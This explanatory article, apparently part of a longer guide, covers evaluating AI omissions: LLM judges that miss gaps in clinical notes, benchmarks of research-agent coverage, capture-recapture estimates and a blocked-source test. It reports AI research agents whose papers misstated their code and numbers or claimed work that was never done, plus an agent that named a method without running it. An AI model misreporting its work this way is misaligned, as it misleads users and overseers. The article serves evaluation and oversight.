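Some doctors use AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the transcript of a consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could find such omissions.

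They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing a single error. In 298 pairs they removed the main statement of a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. Most of the results come from 495 of the pairs.

The judges read both the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues varied three things: whether the judge checked only accuracy or completeness as well, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether they asked it once or combined eight answers. This gave eight designs. For each, they calculated:

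discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, although the judge had the whole transcript and half of the designs included an explicit question about completeness.

Discrimination makes a judge look better than it would be in practice, because a hospital has one note and no clean version to compare it with. Fox and colleagues therefore also measured how often each judge flagged notes when assessing them one at a time. They counted detection as usable if the judge flagged at most 10% of clean notes and flagged notes with omissions more often than clean ones, by more than chance. None of the eight designs met both criteria. The two that flagged the most omissions, about 40–42%, also flagged 32% of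 clean notes.

### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judges. When they deleted the line "omissions are NOT errors" from one judge's prompt, the share of omissions it flagged fell slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with each of the three wordings, and its discrimination was still only 0.56.

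Combining eight answers instead of asking once increased discrimination by an average of 0.036. The researchers also used an optimiser, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its best rewrite of the strongest of the eight designs added only 0.004 on notes the optimiser had not used.

Giving a judge more room to reason helped somewhat. With one prompt, discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. But performance on added and altered content also improved, and the gap between that and performance on omissions grew.

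The explanation is much the same as in *AbsenceBench*. When a note contains an invented examination, the judge can quote the sentence and look for it in the transcript. But when the judge is asked only whether anything is missing, it has no particular sentence to look up.

### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues turned the open question into many small ones. They did this in two ways.

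In the first, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This caught 72 of the 293 notes with omissions (24.6%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 112 clean ones (2.7%).

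In the second, the judge is given a single prompt to list the facts and then check them one by one. The optimiser had written this prompt, but it worked only when the judge had enough room to follow it. The judge caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. This cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the longer process.

| Judge | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
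|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Facts listed first, each checked separately | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in a single call | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

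A judge that received the list of facts but still gave one overall score achieved only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

The number of omissions caught also depended heavily on how the software combined those verdicts. Clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a small difference because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the percentage. On a smaller set of notes, Fox and colleagues compared two rules that used the same verdicts and each wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean notes. A cut-off on the percentage caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note that was missing a critical fact caught 20.6%.

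Both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when the note also mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. Separate checks missed the omission in all 57 such notes, and the single call caught it in four. Checking facts separately also made the judge worse at detecting added or altered content, so a hospital would need another check for those errors.

Performance also changed on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. The two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which reviewers had verified no fault. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold for the single call, it caught 32.2% of the notes with verified omissions and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. An operator who borrows either method should expect to reset the threshold for its own documents.

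People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. That was a different task, and the physicians still missed most of both.

### What carries over to research reports

The clinical judges had a transcript containing everything the note should have recorded, so a model could list the facts from it. A judge of research reports usually has no such complete source. A judge reading the Velan report has no copy of the 2025 trial and can't get one from the agent's notes. If a model listed every fact in the sources the agent did read, the list would contain nothing about infections doubling. The judge could use it to see that the agent had ignored a finding in one of the small trials, but not to learn what was behind the login page.

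A judge of research reports is therefore likely to do worse than the clinical judges if simply asked whether a report is complete. The exact percentages don't carry over in any case. The main results come from one family of judge models, and each test note had only one planted error. A second family also showed a large gap between additions and omissions, but one of its judges detected omissions in single notes well enough to be useful.

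Asking about named items should carry over better, because the coverage record already lists the sources. For each key source, code can look up whether the agent read it in full. If the agent did not, a judge can answer a narrow question, such as "Does the summary state that the agent could not read the 2025 trial?" The judge then only has to look for a sentence, which models do well.

The record can also serve as the placeholder that helped in *AbsenceBench*. Fox and colleagues point out that a judge of clinical notes can't mark the gaps without first locating them. When a source is blocked, however, the fetch tool detects it, so the software can give the judge the row marked "blocked" along with the report. The judge then has text that marks the gap. This is an inference from two other tasks, and someone should test it on research reports before relying on it.

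The result on percentages applies quite directly: an operator should flag any report that omits an unread key source, however high its overall coverage.

Fox and colleagues also found that reference documents can be unreliable. Before building their pairs, they compared 98 notes by clinicians, which researchers use as model answers, with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages per note were 10.7 and 7.1 in the two collections. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. A reference report that another AI agent wrote using only the sources it could open is unlikely to be more complete.

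### Papers that did not match the work behind them

A check can find more if it compares the report with the files from the run. In a preprint dated October 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere did this with 135 papers by AI agents.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up research to 15 of their papers. Nine agents attempted every project, and each had to submit a paper, code and experiment logs. A judge running GPT-6 Astra inspected all of these and graded each submission four times. Its detailed criteria, which the scientists had reviewed, covered honesty, completeness and scientific quality.

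None of the 135 submissions met all the criteria, and 114 failed on integrity. Three faults were the most common, and many papers had more than one:

| Fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper did not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in the files | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed | 68 |

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) presents this as evidence of the limits of checking final manuscripts. That is a fair inference, but the figure of 114 comes from a judge that had the code and logs, so it does not measure how many of the failures a reader could have caught from the papers alone. Such a reader could catch two numbers in the same paper that contradict each other, but would need the code and logs to find that a number contradicts a log or that an experiment never ran.

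These were mostly faults in experiments, but a fetch log can expose a false claim to have read a trial in the same way.

A simple check can accept wrong numbers even when it has access to the agent's files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. One paper gave a result as 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a setting, not a result.

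Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it could certify only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also correct. A person should therefore check the claims it cannot certify rather than assume they are wrong.

The number of failures also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria, it passed twice as many on integrity as the original judge had. Both judges ranked the agents, grouped by developer, in the same order, so comparisons between developers may be more reliable than the pass rates.

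Agents were poor at checking their own work. Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence.

In one of these runs, a completeness check counted correctly but still missed four planned experiments. An agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings each, but its list of experiments to run included those types at only one setting. To check that it had finished, the agent wrote a program that compared the results with that list. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, and the agent trusted this result in its later reviews too. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed all four missing experiments.

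## Measuring coverage and testing an agent for silent omission

To measure source coverage properly, an operator needs a denominator that does not come from the agent's own coverage record. There are four practical ways to get one:

| Denominator | Strength | Error |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's list of key sources | It can include closed sources and mark the ones that could change the conclusion | It omits whatever the expert does not know about |
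| The references of an existing review | It costs almost nothing and includes closed papers that the reviewers obtained | It stops at the review's last search and follows the review's scope |
| A set of expected facts | It tests what the report tells the reader | An agent can state a fact without having read the best source for it |
| Overlap between independent runs | It needs no expert and no earlier review | It cannot count sources that no run can reach |

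### Lists from experts and earlier reviews

An expert should list the key sources before seeing the report, because a confidently written report can make its selection of sources look natural. A wound-care specialist might name ten on Velan, including the 2025 trial. The operator then counts how many of the ten the agent read in full. Ten sources give only a coarse percentage, but they are enough to expose a serious gap.

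Experts' time is the main cost. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for grading research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work for about 2,500 expert-written criteria. Naming a source should take less time than writing a criterion, but few operators can afford an expert for every question. Experts also overlook recent papers and work in neighbouring fields. Comparing lists that two experts wrote separately gives some idea of how much each missed.

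The reference list of a systematic review takes less work to use, and people have already screened it for relevance, but it lacks anything the reviewers could not obtain. The review of palliative nursing in Saudi Arabia would make a very poor denominator. Its reviewers failed to retrieve 100 of 114 reports, so an agent that read only the other 14 would score 100%. The operator should also keep the review away from the agent during the test, so that the agent can't raise its score by copying the references.

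Sometimes the agent finds eligible studies that the review missed. Suppose a review includes 25 trials, and the agent finds 15 of them plus five others that qualify. The agent found 60% of the review's trials. It found 67% of the combined list of 30, and the review found 83%. Neither list is complete, so these figures are relative. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that checked its own search against the references of two earlier surveys, describes its result as relative, not absolute, recall.

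### DRBench Pro

Checking a report against a list of expected facts shows how much of its subject it covers. In the benchmark *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (October 2026) built such lists from Wikipedia. They chose 48 starting articles in 24 fields and followed links outwards for up to three steps. From each resulting tree they took three research cases, each with ten main branches. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a question for each case and a criterion, or rubric, for each link in it. The agent sees only the question. The 144 cases have 44,102 rubrics in total, or about 306 each.

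In one case, the task is to write a history of "roguelike" video games. A rubric one step from the starting article checks whether the report names the 1980 game *Rogue* as the forerunner of the genre. A second rubric, two steps away, checks whether the report says that death in *Rogue* is permanent. A third checks whether it says that players get around this by backing up and restoring their saved games.

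An LLM judge marks each rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and only the first of these earns credit. A simple percentage would not show whether a report covered many branches thinly or a few in detail, so Huang and colleagues calculate breadth and depth separately. Let *x* be 1 if the report covers a link and 0 if it does not. A link at the end of a chain scores *x* on both measures. For any other link:

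breadth = 0.6*x* + 0.4 × (average breadth of the links beyond it)

depth = 0.25*x* + 0.75 × *k* × (weighted average depth of the links beyond it)

Here *k* is 1 if the report covers the link and 0.75 if it doesn't, so a gap in a chain reduces the credit for whatever lies beyond it. The weighted average favours the best-covered links, with each one counting half as much as the one ranked above it. Suppose a branch consists of one main fact with two further facts beyond it:

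| The report covers | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| The main fact only | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The main fact and one further fact | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both further facts but not the main one | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A case's breadth is the plain average across its ten branches, while its depth again gives more weight to the best branches. The case's overall score is √(breadth × depth), so high depth can't make up for very low breadth.

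Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score of the 16 agents, at 57.04%, with 53.09% for breadth and 61.91% for depth. Grok 4.5 came second with 50.98%.

These scores measure what knowledge a report covers, not which sources the agent read. An agent satisfies a rubric if its report states the fact, whether it read the original paper, read a summary or remembered the fact from training. Because every rubric comes from Wikipedia, a result that appears only in a subscription journal is unlikely to have one, so an agent could skip the 2025 Velan trial without lowering its score. ReportBench, an older benchmark that Huang and colleagues cite, is closer to a test of source coverage because it measures how many of a published survey's references a report recovers.

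The percentages also depend on which model draws up the list. Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the trees, questions and rubrics, and compared four agents on ten cases from each version. Claude Opus 5 averaged 56.84% on the original cases and 40.20% on the rebuilt ones. The four agents ranked in the same order on both versions, so the benchmark is better for comparing agents than for estimating how much of a subject each one covers.

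When writing a report, an agent can also leave out information that it successfully retrieved. On 24 cases, Huang and colleagues applied the rubrics to both the material that seven models had retrieved and their final reports. The reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the rubrics that the retrieved material had fully covered. Better access would not have prevented these losses, some of which were probably sensible cuts.

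### Questions with a complete answer

Some questions have a finite list of correct answers. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 research questions in 17 fields for *DeepSearchQA*, and most of the questions seem to call for a list. One requires listing every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data from 2023. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the expected answer, and the researchers then resolved any disagreements.

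Gupta and colleagues measure precision and recall against the full list and combine them into an F1 score. They also count how often the agent's list is exactly right. In the results published in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent led with an F1 score of 81.9, but only 66.1% of its answers were exactly right. An agent that lists nine of ten countries and adds no wrong ones gets an F1 score of about 95, even though its answer is incomplete.

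Gupta and colleagues grade only the final list, so their scores give no credit for admitting a gap and can't distinguish an honest stop from a wrong answer. One question asked which major US airports had improved their punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that apparently held all the data, reported that it could not open it, and stopped. Gemini's agent also came across the data, kept searching elsewhere, and got part of the answer. Gemini's persistence was useful, but GPT-5 Pro had told the user exactly which file to open.

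### Asking the agent how much it has missed

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the share of a document's passages that an agent retrieves. The agent receives the abstract of a Wikipedia article or a survey of machine-learning research and has to write queries that retrieve the remaining passages. At best, agents retrieved 42.5% of the passages for Wikipedia and 29.2% for the surveys. The six models tested were small or already old, so current agents may do much better.

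Showing the agent where its gaps were made a large difference. Qwen3-235B found 41.0% of the Wikipedia passages when it worked from a list of those it had already retrieved, and 57.6% when the researchers gave it the article's outline with a "missing" marker at each gap. A coverage record would give a real agent only part of such an outline.

Kim and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the share of passages it had found. These estimates were biased, so they measured the errors on documents where they knew the true share, then set a margin wide enough to cover 90% of the errors. If an agent estimates 70% and the margin is 25 points, a cautious user should assume it found 45%. An operator could calibrate a research agent the same way, but only with questions similar to the ones it will face. The margin would also not account for paywalls if every passage in the calibration set is open,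 as in SeekerGym.

### Feedback on the research process

A list of expected facts can help an agent improve its report. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, using 50 research tasks with expert-written criteria. After each report, a separate model looked at which criteria the report had met and missed, and identified what had gone wrong in the research. It then advised the agent on what to investigate further and which kinds of evidence to look for, without supplying the answers. For comparison, the agents also revised their first reports without outside feedback.

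| Model | First report | Revised without feedback | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Without feedback, the agents did more research but did not direct it at their gaps. One round of feedback added between 8 and 15 points. In the second round, GPT-4.1 lost 23.6% of the criteria it had met, because it rewrote the whole report and kept only 27% of its citations. An operator should therefore measure coverage again after every revision.

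The feedback came from a model that had seen the marking criteria, which an ordinary user does not have. But a user with an expert's list can give similar feedback, such as "look for trials that measured infections, and check the trial registers".

Feedback did not help when the agent could not get the evidence. In one task, GPT-4.1 analysed the cash flow of CME Group, a financial exchange company, from its official filings. After being advised to use the quarterly filings, it found some of the figures but reported that the operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2025 was unavailable. The calculations that needed this figure failed, and the overall score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

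### Estimating the total from overlapping runs

If there is no list, an operator can run the agent twice and compare what it finds. Biologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose run A finds 40 relevant sources and run B finds 30, with 20 in common. Run B found half of run A's sources. If it also found half of all the relevant sources, then its 30 are half of 60:

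estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the runs found 50 different sources (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten are missing and combined coverage is about 83%. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total has a standard error of about five, so the true total could easily be 52 or 70.

For larger samples, a formula called Chao1 uses the number of items seen exactly once and exactly twice:

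estimated total = different items seen + (seen once)² ÷ (2 × seen twice)

When many items have been seen only once, many more probably remain unseen. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that was instructed to use capture–recapture to estimate how many useful documents a collection held. The agent named the method but never ran it. Instead, it scaled up from a small sample and estimated that one source held about 100 documents. The Chao1 estimator later gave about 1,498 for that source (391 + 336² ÷ 102). Ordinary code should therefore do this calculation, using the coverage records of the separate runs.

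The method assumes that finding a source in one run makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two runs of the same agent break this assumption, because they use the same model and search engine and tend to find the same prominent sources. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small.

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) shows how large this error can be. Romanov and Niederer ran one prompt three times in each of the deep research tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompt asked for research articles on decomposition, the technique of splitting a problem into smaller ones for a language model. The nine runs cited 157 different papers, of which only three appeared in every run. On average, two ChatGPT runs shared 31% of the papers that either cited, compared with 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini.

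The overlap between ChatGPT's runs measured the pool of papers that ChatGPT tends to cite, which was much smaller than the literature. ChatGPT cited about 20 papers per run, so an overlap of 31% means that two runs shared nine or ten. From that, capture–recapture estimates a total of about 42. The three ChatGPT runs found 40 papers altogether, so the search was almost complete by this estimate, but Claude and Gemini cited another 117 papers that ChatGPT never did.

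The prompt called for only "a number of" articles, so a tool may have found an article and left it out. An operator who wants a usable estimate should ask for every relevant source. Removing invented and duplicate references before making the estimate also helps. Gemini made up three references, and false references make the estimated total too high because they usually appear in only one run.

Capture–recapture cannot count sources that neither run can reach. Suppose 25 more relevant articles are on a site that blocks the agent and keeps its pages out of the search index. Neither run can find them, so the overlap stays the same and the estimate is still 60, when the true total is 85. More runs of the same kind would make the estimate look more precise but would not correct it.

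The operator can solve part of this problem by counting every source identified, including those the agent saw only as a title, such as the 2025 Velan trial. For sources that never come up, a run with a library login or a different search engine is more useful than repeating the same run. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to incomplete logs of agents' actions, sets out six conditions for using it. An operator who can't defend the method's assumptions should report the overlap between runs and leave out the estimated total.

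### Putting bounds on a conclusion

Coverage figures don't show how wrong a conclusion could be. For a claim about the share of studies that support something, simple arithmetic gives the limits. Suppose an agent identifies 20 studies and reads 12 in full, as in the hospital's record, and nine of the 12 support the claim. Support among the studies it read is 75%. The other eight could all oppose the claim or all support it:

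lowest possible support = 9 ÷ 20 = 45%

highest possible support = (9 + 8) ÷ 20 = 85%

The agent can't state that most of the 20 studies support the claim, because 45% is less than half. It would need two more supporting studies to establish a majority (11 ÷ 20 = 55%), so the user can also see how much more reading might settle the question.

Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds assume nothing about the unread studies, so they are wide but remain valid even if publishers' access rules hide one kind of result more than another. Abstracts can narrow them. If the agent has abstracts for three of the eight unread studies and all three report support, the lower bound rises to 60% (12 ÷ 20), assuming the abstracts are accurate. The report should give the bounds with and without the abstracts.

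The bounds cover only the identified sources. If ten more relevant studies exist, support could be anywhere from 30% (9 ÷ 30) to 90% (27 ÷ 30).

Counting studies also treats a trial with 90 patients as equal to one with 4,000. In the original Velan example, the two small trials had 210 patients between them, and the unread one had 4,000. The agent had read results for only about 5% of the patients, and the results for the other 95% could favor either conclusion. When studies differ this much in size, the report should also give the bounds by number of patients.

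An average has no such natural limits, but an agent can calculate what the unread studies would have to show to cancel the result, and a clinician can judge whether that is plausible. Suppose wounds healed an average of two days sooner with Velan in the 12 studies the agent read. If all 20 studies count equally, the eight unread ones would have to show healing an average of three days slower to cancel the benefit (12 × 2 ÷ 8).

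### A blocked-source test

Measuring coverage shows what an agent missed, but not whether it would have told the user. An operator can test this by deliberately blocking sources and checking what the report discloses. None of the benchmarks discussed here does this for research agents, although one that does may well exist. The fault-injection studies broke agents' tools, but in short tasks that did not end in a cited report. *DRNOISE* (2026) uses a similar design. It keeps the task, the truthful records and the search interface the same and adds one plausible document with a conflicting answer, whereas a blocked-source test would remove a document.

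The operator starts with questions that have a known key source and runs the agent on them with no sources blocked. If the agent doesn't find the key source, or reaches a conclusion that doesn't depend on it, blocking that source will reveal little, so the operator should choose another. Each question needs several of these unblocked runs, since Romanov and Niederer's results show how much the sources can vary from one run to the next.

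For the blocked runs, the operator puts a small program between the agent and the web. It passes most pages through unchanged but replaces the key source with one of these:

| Reply | What the agent receives | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Login required | A 401 error | Loud |
| Bot refused | A 403 error | Loud |
| Preview | A 200 status, the abstract and one paragraph | Quiet |
| Cut-off text | A 200 status and the first third of the article | Quiet |
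| Wrong page | A 200 status and the journal's homepage | Quiet |

Both sets of runs should use saved copies of the search results and other pages, so that changes on the live web don't affect the comparison. The program also has to block preprints and other full copies of the source. In a separate set of runs, the operator can leave one copy accessible to see whether the agent looks for it.

The model may have learned the contents of a well-known paper in training, so it is safer to use papers published after its training or to plant an invented article in the saved pages. The operator should also note a detail that appears only in the full text, such as the infection rate in one subgroup. If that detail turns up in a blocked run, either the block failed or the model had already learned it.

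The operator then compares each report with its log and scores four things:

| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Blocked sources that the report names as not read in full, with the true reason |
| Substitution | Blocked sources that the agent replaced with something else, with and without a label |
| Change in the conclusion | Blocked runs that reach a different conclusion from the open runs, or withhold one |
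| False reports of gaps | Sources that the agent read in full but the report describes as unread |

Disclosure should be scored only for runs in which the agent tried to open the source. A run in which it never found the source or never tried to open it also shows a gap in coverage, but doesn't test how the agent handles a block. Loud blocks, such as 401 errors, should be scored separately from quiet ones, such as previews. Otherwise, an agent that discloses every 401 error but no previews would get a middling score that hides the difference.

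Changes in the conclusion need interpretation. Suppose the agent recommends gauze in the open runs because of the 2025 trial. If it recommends Velan once the trial is blocked, the missing source has misled it. If it withholds a recommendation and explains why, it has behaved correctly. If it still recommends gauze, it may have found the result in a news story, which is acceptable only if the report cites that story.

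False reports of gaps matter because an agent could get a perfect disclosure score by adding the same warning to every report. Requiring each warning to name the source rules out generic warnings. The open runs reveal warnings that name a source but are false, such as a claim that the agent could not read the 2025 trial when the trial was open and the agent read all of it.

### How many blocked sources are enough

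If an agent encounters 30 blocked sources and discloses every one, its true rate of silent omission could still be about 10%. This limit comes from the "rule of three", which *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses to decide when to stop collecting data. The rule says that if something has not happened in *n* trials, its rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. An agent that hides one blocked source in ten would still pass a test of 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

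If 15 of the blocks were loud and 15 quiet, the limit for each type is 20%. One undisclosed source among the 30 raises the overall limit to about 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 blocked sources with no silent omissions.

The rule assumes that the operator fixed the number of trials in advance and that the trials are independent. An agent that mishandles one publisher's preview will probably do so every time, so ten runs on each of three questions are not equivalent to 30 different sources. The result also applies only to sources like those in the test. An operator who tested medical journals has learned little about news sites. Operators should also repeat the test after changing the model, the fetch tool or the report template.
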